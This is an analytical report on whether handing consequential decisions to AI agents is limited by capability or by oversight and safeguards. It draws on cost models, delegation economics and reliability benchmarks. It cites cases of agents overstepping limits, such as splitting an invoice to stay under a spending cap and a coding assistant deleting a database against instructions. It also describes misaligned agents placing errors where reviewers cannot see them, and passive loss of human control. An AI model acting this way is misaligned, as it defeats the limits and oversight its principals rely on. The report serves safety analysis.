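# What limits handing consequential decisions to AI agents: capability, or oversight and safeguards

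## The question and what would count as an answer

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money, while a plain chatbot can only answer. This is close to the definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the Claude models the company sells. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that agents pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. That wording fits many products, but it makes limited oversight part of the definition. This report defines agents by their tools instead, because how much oversight they get and need is in dispute.

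Companies have adopted AI agents quickly but given them little authority. In a November 2026 survey of large US companies by PYMNTS, a news and research firm that covers payments, 89% used agentic AI, but only 20% would let an agent complete tasks with approval or act independently. This may be because agents cannot yet decide well enough, or because organisations lack the means to supervise, limit and correct them.

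A company might use an AI agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note and, if it has the authority, instructs the bank to pay. Most of these decisions are small, but a decision is consequential when it has legal or similarly serious effects on people, involves large sums, or is hard to reverse (statutes have their own wording for this). Paying sixty euros for printer paper to a supplier the company has used for ten years meets none of these criteria. Paying four hundred thousand euros to a new supplier whose bank details arrived by email yesterday probably meets two, because the sum is large and the payment may be hard to reverse, though the agent follows the same steps for both payments.

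*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats the severity of a failure and the reversibility of an action as separate properties of a task. It also includes verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result. Anyone can check an invoice for forty chairs against the delivery note, but it is harder to judge whether a consultant's advice was worth the fee.

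### From advice to unsupervised action

Delegation means giving an agent the authority to put a decision into effect, with or without a person's approval. Engineers have graded degrees of delegation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles to the levels that regulators and carmakers use for self-driving cars.

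Four steps are enough to describe handing payments over to the invoice agent. In the first, the agent only advises, marking an invoice as correct or doubtful, and a clerk makes the payment. In the second, approval of each action, the agent prepares the payment and the clerk releases it. In the third, supervision with a veto, the agent pays by itself while the clerk watches the queue and can stop a payment before the bank processes it. In the fourth, the agent pays unsupervised, and the clerk learns of the payment afterwards from the ledger.

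In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. They also argue that developers can choose the level separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can stop for permission before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. An agent with little autonomy may therefore still be capable, and its level of autonomy alone can't show why a company chose that level.

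An approval step also doesn't guarantee that the approver is in control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. The invoice agent chooses what to show the clerk and how to summarise it. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive of Basware, which sells invoice software and so has an interest here, says that a person who faces a few hundred recommendations by lunchtime, with no reasons attached, is clicking rather than reviewing. The company then formally approves every payment, although the agent is acting almost unsupervised.

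### What "trust" runs together

PYMNTS sums up its survey by saying that adoption outpaces trust. But a finance director who says they don't trust an agent to pay invoices could mean several things that call for different remedies.

She may doubt the agent's capability, or how well it can do the task, which testers usually measure as an average success rate. For example, it may not be able to work out what the company owes when a supplier delivers half an order and bills for all of it. If nothing else is wrong, this failure is more a nuisance than a danger, because the clerk sees the bad results and stops using the agent for such cases.

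Reliability is whether an agent performs consistently, withstands small changes, signals its likely failures and keeps its errors small. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes these four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and develops metrics for each. An invoice agent with an excellent average score can still pay an invoice on Monday that it refused on Friday, or make mistakes when a supplier's system changes the order in which it writes dates.

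Alignment is whether the agent pursues what its users and developers intend, including staying within the authority they gave it. Suppose an agent may pay up to 5,000 euros without asking and is told to clear the invoice backlog by Friday. It splits a 12,000-euro invoice into three payments of 4,000. Every payment is arithmetically correct, the supplier is owed the money, and the agent would do the same thing every time, so the failure is not one of capability or of reliability in the sense of consistency. These categories overlap somewhat. Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment out of their study, but one of their metrics counts breaches of set constraints, including unauthorised actions.

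The remaining doubts concern what surrounds the agent. Human oversight is people's ability to see what the agent does, understand it, and stop or reverse it in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that assigning a person to oversee an agent does not provide this ability, because agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them and because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias). Safeguards are technical and organisational limits around the agent, such as restricted permissions, logs, spending caps, approval steps and ways to undo its actions. In the Basware executive's example, an agent can read a supplier's record but cannot change the bank details in it. The finance system enforces that limit regardless of the agent's instructions. Without it, one forged letter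 that fools a generally excellent agent can redirect all of that supplier's future payments to a thief.

Weak oversight and missing safeguards do no visible harm until the agent makes a mistake, so a company can have both problems for a year without any sign of them in its accounts.

Another part is accountability, meaning who answers for the result. When the 400,000 euros go to the wrong account, responsibility could fall on the developer of the model, the vendor who built the agent on it, the manager who set the limits or the clerk who clicked. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. It can arise even if all the other parts work as well as anyone could ask, because rare losses still happen and somebody has to bear them. The problem already occurs in practice. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers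 in companies with revenue above $500 million, 37% of whom said that AI had confused who owns a decision.

### Two answers and a third

The strong form of the capability answer is that agents are impressive on average, but the average is the wrong measure because it doesn't show where the errors will fall. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and gets 99% right, leaving 100 wrong payments. If all the errors are among the 500 invoices in foreign currencies, a clerk can check those 500 and the company keeps most of the saving. If the errors could be anywhere, the clerk has to check all 10,000, and the agent saves very little. On this view, organisations keep people in charge because they correctly understand their agents' limits.

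Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also cite incidents such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a production database despite instructions that forbade it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, concluded that existing techniques reduce failures but that none can yet ensure the reliability that critical domains require. Both works date from early 2026 and models have improved since, so the error rates will have changed. Still, they establish that reliability does not automatically follow capability. A benchmark can't show that firms hold back from delegating decisions to agents for this reason.

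According to the oversight answer, an agent that errs no more often than a human clerk still gets less authority because it lacks comparable safeguards, or because those safeguards can't keep up with its speed. Clerks make mistakes and some steal, but companies let them pay bills because signing limits, second signatures and audits keep the damage small and reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues name the lack of adaptive and robust deployment frameworks as one of the key limiting factors for AI in high-stakes settings.

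The best-known evidence on this side comes from Anthropic, which found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in its coding tool nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and that the rise was smooth across model releases. If capability alone had set the pace, each new model should have produced a jump. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", a gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. This is evidence that something besides capability holds users back, but it need not be a lack of oversight. Anthropic's possible explanations for the rise include users' growing familiarity with the tool and their more ambitious tasks. The company also sells the models, and the finding comes from software work, where people can check a result by running it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output may take much more effort in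 law, medicine or finance.

That remark leads to the third possibility, that the answer depends on the decision. Agents may already be good enough to pay a repeat invoice that matches its purchase order, and a spending cap may be all that is missing. An agent handling a request to change a supplier's bank details must be able to spot a clever fraud, so its own judgement could be the obstacle. Refusing to pay a small supplier in a dispute might ruin the supplier, so it may call for a person who can answer for the refusal, however good the agent and its controls become. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on agent security, holds that accountable people must settle in advance which actions are reversible, which need review beforehand and which nobody may delegate. A company that follows this advice will have a list of decisions, and the obstacle may differ from one decision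 to another.

### A test for the binding limit

A binding limit is the obstacle whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would lead to more delegation. The idea comes from development economics. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) describes how Ghana expanded schooling rapidly after 1970 while its income per head stagnated, and how incomes boomed in Thailand despite less progress in schooling. Poor schooling was a real problem in Ghana, but more schooling did not bring growth, which suggests that something else was scarcer. Likewise, agents can be unreliable and oversight can be poor without either being the binding limit on delegation.

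The test is therefore whether delegation would grow if models improved but controls (human oversight and safeguards) did not, and whether it would grow in the reverse case.

| Better models alone | Better controls alone | What binds |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation grows | No change | Capability, reliability or alignment |
| No change | Delegation grows | Oversight or safeguards |
| Delegation grows | Delegation grows | Either improvement can substitute for the other |
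| No change | No change | Something else, such as law or accountability, or both together |

If delegation requires both a better agent and better controls, as in the bottom row, improving only one changes nothing, and an observer could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Clean versions of the experiment are rare because vendors tend to release better models and better controls together. Santos and Hani list indirect signs of a binding constraint: people pay a high price to relax it, they look for ways around it, and activities that depend heavily on the scarce thing stay rare. By the last sign, if oversight is the binding constraint, agents should be most common where their work is easy to check. Software engineering fits that description, and it accounts for nearly half of the tool use that Anthropic recorded among its business customers. But agents are also unusually good at writing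 software, so we would expect the same pattern if capability were the limit.

### Why reliability is the hard case

Both the capability camp and the oversight camp claim reliability as their own, with some reason. Rabanser and colleagues count an agent's ability to recognise that it is likely to fail as a dimension of reliability, a property of the agent that current models have too little of. Anthropic counts the same behaviour, an agent stopping to ask when unsure, as a form of oversight. Limits on the size of errors can also come from either source. A company's losses from an invoice agent's mistakes may be the same whether the agent has learned to be careful with large sums or the bank rejects anything above 5,000 euros.

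An improvement counts as a capability gain if a new model makes fewer or more predictable errors under the same controls, and as a gain in oversight and safeguards if the same model causes less damage because of a cap, a delay before payment or a better-designed review queue. Measuring an agent's errors also counts as oversight, because a company that learns the error rate for each type of invoice may then delegate the safe types without changing the agent. The claim that "agents are too unreliable" can therefore mean that they fail too much or that nobody knows where they fail, and only the first meaning supports the answer that capability is the limit.

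### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

A capability limit partly enforces itself, because a company whose agent pays the wrong people loses money and takes the authority back. Missing oversight doesn't prompt the same correction. A company can hand over authority that it can't supervise, and while the agent does well on average, the company's results will look better than a cautious competitor's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes managers giving way to AI decision-makers without setting out to surrender authority, because refusing would put their firm at an immediate economic disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues call the outcome passive loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI for decisions undermines human control without any system trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be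 enough to prevent this.

People dispute these forecasts. The companies that develop AI are an early case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, estimates that staff at these companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. It cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives a company racing its competitors a strong reason to remove the human. People still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating those decisions soon, though none can guarantee that its agents are aligned.

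## What theory says about when to let an agent decide

Economists studied delegation for decades before AI agents existed, and much of their reasoning fits a simple model in which the average burden of a decision is the work of making it plus the expected loss from mistakes.

### The expected cost of a decision

A clerk working alone costs w + hL per invoice, where w is the cost of the clerk's work, h is the clerk's error rate and L is the loss from an error. An agent working alone costs a + eL, where a is the price of running the agent and e is its error rate. A reviewer costs another c per invoice but catches a share d of the agent's errors, so an agent with a reviewer costs a + c + e(1 − d)L. Review saves money only if c is less than edL, the losses it prevents.

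Human review is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 60% of errors, and each error costs $10,000. If the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, review is worth $120 per invoice. If a new model gets only 0.2% wrong, review is worth $12, which is less than it costs. But on invoices where an error costs $1,000,000, reviewing the new model's work is worth $1,200, so review should continue. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents. Under this condition, no single confidence threshold suits every field, because errors in different fields cost different amounts.

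The next table adds a clerk who costs $30 per invoice and gets 1% wrong, and an agent that costs $1 to run. These figures are invented.

| Agent's error rate and loss per error | Clerk alone | Agent with reviewer | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, $10,000 | $130 | $101 | $201 |
| 0.2%, $10,000 | $130 | $29 | $21 |
| 2%, $1,000,000 | $10,030 | $8,021 | $20,001 |
| 0.2%, $1,000,000 | $10,030 | $821 | $2,001 |

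In the third row, the agent errs twice as often as the clerk, yet the agent with a reviewer costs less than the clerk alone. This comparison favors the agent, because the company could also give the clerk a reviewer. The clerk would then cost $4,050, and the company would keep using the clerk until the agent improved.

In the model, the best policy for a class of similar decisions is to review all of them or none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers follow this policy, in 540 separate sessions. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. Almost every reviewer checked all the lines or none, and the switch from none to all came near that rate. However, the reviewers were told how much time to count for lookups and missed errors, which companies rarely know.

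Partial review makes sense when errors spread, for example when one wrong supplier record spoils every later payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that an unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. In its illustrative figures, an agent should take 78% of its actions without review when the expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of review, 8% when it is four fifths of that cost, and none when it is higher than that cost.

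### When better agents can replace better oversight

The rate of uncaught errors is e(1 − d), so halving the agent's error rate lowers it as much as halving the share of errors the reviewer misses. In the first row of the table, the company can justify using the agent either by adding a reviewer or by finding a model that errs on fewer than 1.29% of invoices. Capability and oversight are substitutes here, so it makes little sense to ask which is the limit.

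Capability and oversight stop being substitutes if the company sets a strict ceiling on uncaught errors. Suppose the finance director accepts at most one in 2,000 payments. If the agent makes errors on 2% of payments and a reviewer catches 60% of them, one payment in 125 has an uncaught error. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors would reduce this to one in 1,250, and so would a reviewer who misses a tenth as many. Neither improvement is enough alone, but together they reduce the rate to one in 12,500.

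Sometimes a more accurate agent and a better reviewer are still not enough. Expected cost is an average over many decisions, and a company may be ruined before it has made enough of them for the average to apply. Suppose that any uncaught error would irreversibly ruin the company. With e at 0.2% and d at 0.6, a company that makes 10,000 such decisions is almost certain to be ruined. If the agent becomes ten times as accurate, the chance of ruin is still about 55%, and if the reviewer also misses only a tenth as many errors, it is about 8%. A human clerk who errs 1% of the time would do worse. A safeguard that reduces L, such as a spending cap or a delay before payment, helps in this case.

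Errors that share a cause are also hard to handle. An agent with a 0.2% error rate that processes 10,000 invoices, at $10,000 per error, loses $200,000 on average. If the errors are independent, the loss will rarely fall outside $100,000 to $300,000. If one fault makes every invoice in a batch wrong, the same average can mean no loss in 499 batches out of 500 and a $100 million loss in the other. A shared cause can make the fault easier to find. If a reviewer has an independent 60% chance of catching each error, ten spot checks would miss a wholly wrong batch only about once in 10,000 times. But if the reviewer can't recognise that kind of error, checking all 10,000 invoices won't help. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that, for this reason, using AI to check AI produces false confidence. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger across organisations,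 because many organisations depend on a few underlying models and could fail together.

### When nobody knows the error rate

A company has to find out what e is. If it thinks 0.2% and 2% are equally likely, its average estimate is 1.1% and review is worth $66 per invoice, so it keeps the reviewer even if e is actually 0.2%.

For small decisions, a company's own records can show whether an agent is reliable enough to work without review. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, n decisions without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. When an error costs $10,000, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below one in 300, and 900 invoices handled without an error are enough to show that the agent is below that rate. When an error costs $1,000,000, the break-even rate is one in 30,000, and showing that the agent is below it takes 90,000 invoices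 without an error. Few companies handle that many invoices of that size, and a new model or a new mix of suppliers may restart the count. For rare decisions with high stakes, an agent could therefore already be good enough without any one company being able to show it from its own records. A company could instead test the agent in advance, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that thorough testing of agents that work in many steps costs more than most deployers can afford.

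### What economists learned from delegating to people

The discussion so far has treated every error as an accident, but economists usually start from an agent with interests of its own. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided the cost of delegating into three parts. The principal, who delegates, spends money on monitoring, which includes budget limits and operating rules as well as watching the agent. The agent spends money on bonding, which means guaranteeing good conduct or compensation. The residual loss comes from decisions that still differ from those that would serve the principal best. In the cost model, c is a monitoring cost and e(1 − d)L corresponds to the residual loss. Because eliminating that loss usually requires more spending, a company that tolerates some bad decisions may be acting sensibly.

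Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk survive partly because they separate proposing and carrying out decisions from approving and monitoring them. An AI agent that prepares payments for a clerk to release fits this pattern.

A person's approval is worth something only if that person has reason to check what they are approving. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an agent who each spend effort to learn which project is best. An informed principal chooses her own favourite. An uninformed one approves the agent's proposal, because a project she picked blindly might be worse. Let p be the probability that the agent is informed, and α the share of the best possible profit that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. By informing herself, she gains a fraction 1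 − pα of the best possible profit. If α is 0.8, her gain is 60% when the agent is informed half the time and 24% when the agent is informed 95% of the time.

The better the agent is, the less the reviewer gains from checking it. So d can fall as agents improve, even without laziness or automation bias, and isn't a fixed property of the reviewer. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency shift real authority to the agent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds a related effect in a model of AI agents whose risky actions go to a human for approval. Safety is highest when the system refers only some actions, because reviewers tire.

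Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that people show more initiative when their boss can't overrule them. An invoice agent doesn't need that encouragement, so this benefit probably doesn't carry over. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, gives a different argument for delegating. If an agent has to persuade a principal whose aims differ from his, he has reason to distort what he tells her. She may therefore do better to let him decide, if their conflict is small relative to her own uncertainty.

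Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, so an approval step may not be a harmless precaution. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this result, arguing that a veto is better if it deters the agent from poor projects he would otherwise carry out and if such projects are common enough. It is unclear whether a possible refusal deters an AI agent, but a veto can also stop plain mistakes.

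One remedy from this literature, changing the agent's incentives, is largely unavailable for AI. An employer can change a manager's bonus scheme, but a company that rents a model can adjust only the instructions it gives and the workflow around the model. *Behavioural feasible set* calls this "stacked delegation", because the company hands its judgement to a system whose limits the vendor sets and the company cannot renegotiate.

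### When the agent's aims may differ

A misaligned agent's errors don't fall at random, so the average detection rate d can overstate how many of them a reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors in two thirds of cases and none in the rest, so d averages 0.6. If all of the agent's unwanted actions fall in the last third, whether by design or because training rewarded whatever reviewers let through, the effective d is zero.

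*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines how much alignment is enough to justify delegating to an AI agent. The principal, the person deciding whether to delegate, is unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what its reach is, meaning the options open to it and the problems it will meet. The paper distinguishes delegating everything from delegating within a limited context.

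A principal delegates universally when she prefers the agent's choice to her own in every possible decision. If the two share the same values, this requires what Dorst and colleagues (2021) called total trust, which means that for any quantity and any number t, if she learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she must expect at least t as well. If their values can differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition, under technical assumptions such as a rich enough set of possible options. Once she has learned what the agent believes and wants, she must agree with how it ranks any two options.

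The proof needs only one disagreement between the agent and the person delegating. Suppose that, given what the agent believes and wants, the person would prefer option A while the agent would prefer B. Then there is a possible decision in which the choice between A and B matters only when the agent has those beliefs and wants. She would lose by delegating that decision, and universal delegation includes it. Delegating every decision therefore requires near-perfect alignment.

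Much less can be enough for a limited set of decisions. In one example, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and must accept or refuse a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent shares her values but is underconfident. It puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible. If the price were 90 cents and she knew the agent's forecast was 60%, she would want to take the bet, but the agent would refuse it. Still, she should delegate whatever the price, because without the agent she would do no better at any price and worse at some.

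An agent's reach, meaning the options available to it, can matter more than its accuracy or values. Herrmann and colleagues imagine one person who can open three boxes with uncertain payoffs and another who can open those three plus two that contain only gains. Both have the same beliefs and aims. If each box is equally likely to come up, the first person earns 0.67 on average and the second earns 1.9. The first should therefore delegate even if the second keeps a fee of 1, which is a mild form of misalignment. Greater reach can also count against delegating, because it can give an agent access to much worse options.

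This means that a safeguard limiting what the invoice agent can do also lowers how aligned it must be before the company can delegate to it. Suppose the agent tends to pay suppliers a few days earlier than the company would like. It fails the test for universal delegation, but if it can only pay matched invoices, the company loses only a few days' interest. If it can also change bank details and sign contracts, the company needs to know much more about the agent's goals.

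*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) calculates the effect of such a restriction in a medical example. Treating a patient who needs it has a payoff of 1, treating one who doesn't has a payoff of −1, and 40% of patients need treatment. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, for a payoff of zero. The designer then gives an AI a characteristic that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, for a payoff of 0.4. At worst, a hostile AI claims that two thirds of the larger group need treatment when none do. This matches the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats the larger group, and loses 0.6.

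The protection comes from limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI receives only a characteristic that singles out 1% of all patients, it can cause needless treatment for at most that 1%, even if nobody catches it lying. The protection is weaker when about half the patients need treatment, because then the AI could also mislead the designer about the other 99%. Such a cap works best where people already know roughly the right answer for most cases.

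These results assume idealised agents. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case is an AI that knows everything and whose goal is to do harm. Herrmann and colleagues assume agents with consistent beliefs and goals, and accept that neural networks often lack them. They argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify for these agents, it will be harder to justify for opaque ones. They also show how a principal could learn by trial whether to delegate, but note that this helps less as the stakes rise.

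### Which properties of a task should matter

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task that should shape its delegation. Ten of them correspond roughly to terms in the cost model.

| Part of the cost model | Properties of the task |
|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | Complexity, uncertainty, duration |
| Loss per error (L) | Criticality, reversibility, and contextuality (how much sensitive background the agent needs) |
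| Cost and success of review (c and d) | Verifiability, subjectivity |
| Cost of running the agent (a) | Cost, resource requirements |

The eleventh is constraints, the legal and ethical boundaries that apply whatever the costs.

Their framework emphasizes verifiability. Under "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if someone can check the result precisely, and otherwise splits it into smaller parts until someone can. An agent could split a consultant's bill into hours worked, travel costs and reports delivered, and check each one, but no amount of splitting would show whether the advice was good.

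When an agent fails, the system may give the task to another agent if the failed action can be undone, but it must stop or call a person if the action can't be undone and much is at stake. An agent's authority also grows with its record, so a new agent works under transaction caps and mandatory oversight while a proven one runs with little intervention. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. Likewise, a thousand correct payments for printer paper are weak evidence of how an agent will handle a forged request to change bank details.

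The framework Tomašev and colleagues propose doesn't always favour more agents or more checking. For short, predictable tasks with little at stake, the checks can cost more than the task is worth. For very consequential tasks, monitoring may cost so much that a human is the cheaper choice. They don't report a trial of the framework.

### The numbers that theory cannot supply

The answer depends on the values of e, d and L, which the theory does not provide. Agents with nearly the same average error rate can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The reviewer's catch rate is uncertain even in principle when people disagree about what counts as an error. *Oversight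 Has a Capacity* found only moderate agreement among reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions.

The value of review to a firm depends on how much of the loss from an error the firm bears. Catalini and colleagues predict that the cost of automating work will keep falling while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time, so a growing class of tasks will be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They conclude that verification is the binding constraint on growth. That conclusion depends on their assumption about the two costs, and cheaper verification would weaken it. Their argument that a firm can rationally deploy unverified agents when others bear part of the risk is more robust. If an error costs $1,000,000 and the firm pays only 1% of it, reviewing an agent with a 0.2% error rate is worth $1,200 to everyone together but $12 to the firm, so the firm will drop a reviewer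 who costs $20.

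## What tests show about agents' reliability

Tests on fixed sets of tasks are the most direct way to estimate the error rate used in the cost model. By late 2026, AI systems were beating skilled people in some tests of hard judgement. Anyone who thinks agents still can't decide well enough therefore has to examine how they fail, not just their average scores.

### Tests in which AI beats people

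In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* on MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents simulate a panel of doctors. The system starts from a patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diseases as results come in. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, it was right 80.3% of the time, against 46.8% for the doctors.

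The doctors worked alone, although specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The emergency cases were also more clear-cut than those in a real emergency room. Every patient had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and the set excluded people who went straight to intensive care, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). All the exchanges were in writing, and if a patient's file held no answer to a question, the software that supplied the information could generate one. Clinicians checked 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some of the unchecked records may also have wrong diagnoses.

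The simulation also stops at the diagnosis, before any treatment, so the study measures how often the system errs but not how much harm its errors would do. With this kind of score, missing a case of sepsis and confusing two harmless rashes each count as one error.

Another study in Science, from April 2026, came closer to practice by comparing second opinions from AI and from doctors on randomly selected emergency room patients. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That lead is much smaller than in Microsoft's emergency cases, though the two studies used different models and patients. Medical Brief quotes a warning that the April study does not show that AI is safe for routine clinical use. Microsoft plans a trial at a Boston hospital in which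 consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care.

AI has overtaken people on at least one hard judgement besides medical diagnosis. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, against $9,123 for the experts.

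Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear scores, which many consequential decisions lack. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. The lower figure understates the model's relative efficiency because the experts could see the rule, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. Other judgements have no objective score. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research and uses experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. The company estimates that human researchers agree with that key only about 77% of the time.

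Average scores also hid a weakness in the models' research methods. The strongest human runs in TasteVal began by measuring how much results vary by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. A researcher who works this way can produce excellent results without being able to tell which were lucky.

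### Twelve measures of reliability

In a Princeton study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure the aspects of reliability that an average success rate leaves out. They split their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Over repeated runs of a task: same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, same use of time and money |
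| Robustness | Success when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration (does 80% confidence mean 80% success?), discrimination (is confidence higher on successes than on failures?), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Compliance (share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule) and harm severity (how bad the violations are) |

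Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. The study used only the 26 verified airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

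Each agent attempted each task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where the developer allows it. The researchers then reworded every request in five ways, changed the format of the data, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. After each task, the agent rated its confidence, and another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average can hide rare disasters. The separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, which ranges from 0.25 for minor to 1 for serious. This score can still hide differences that would matter to a company that lets an agent move money. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits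 a serious one in 1%.

### What a 90% success rate means over many decisions

An agent's chance of completing a series of tasks without error falls quickly as the series gets longer. If attempts are independent, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets five in a row right in 59% of cases (0.9⁵), and twenty in a row in only 12%. At a 99% success rate, the figure for twenty is 82%, so an invoice agent that handles twenty payments a day would still make at least one mistake on about one day in five.

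This arithmetic assumes that errors fall at random, and the outcome consistency metric tests whether they do. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the metric averages these scores over all tasks. If p is 0.9, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. If p is 0.5, the score is zero, because the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the metric doesn't measure accuracy.

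Suppose two invoice agents each handle 90% of invoices correctly. One succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of invoice, and scores 0.64. The other always fails on the 10% of invoices in foreign currencies but handles the rest correctly, and scores 1. Only the second agent lets the company send the likely mistakes to a clerk and release everything else.

Using only five runs per task makes agents look slightly better than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 0.5 can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, so it would score 0.2 on average instead of zero. One with a true success rate of 0.9 would average 0.71.

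### Which parts of reliability have improved

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Overall reliability is an average of metrics that differ widely.

Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

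In robustness tests, most models coped well when a tool failed or a database returned its columns in a new order, but many did worse when the user phrased the same request differently. For example, some agents might give a clerk different results for "settle this bill" and "pay this invoice", even though the requests mean the same thing. The latest models were modestly better at handling rephrased requests.

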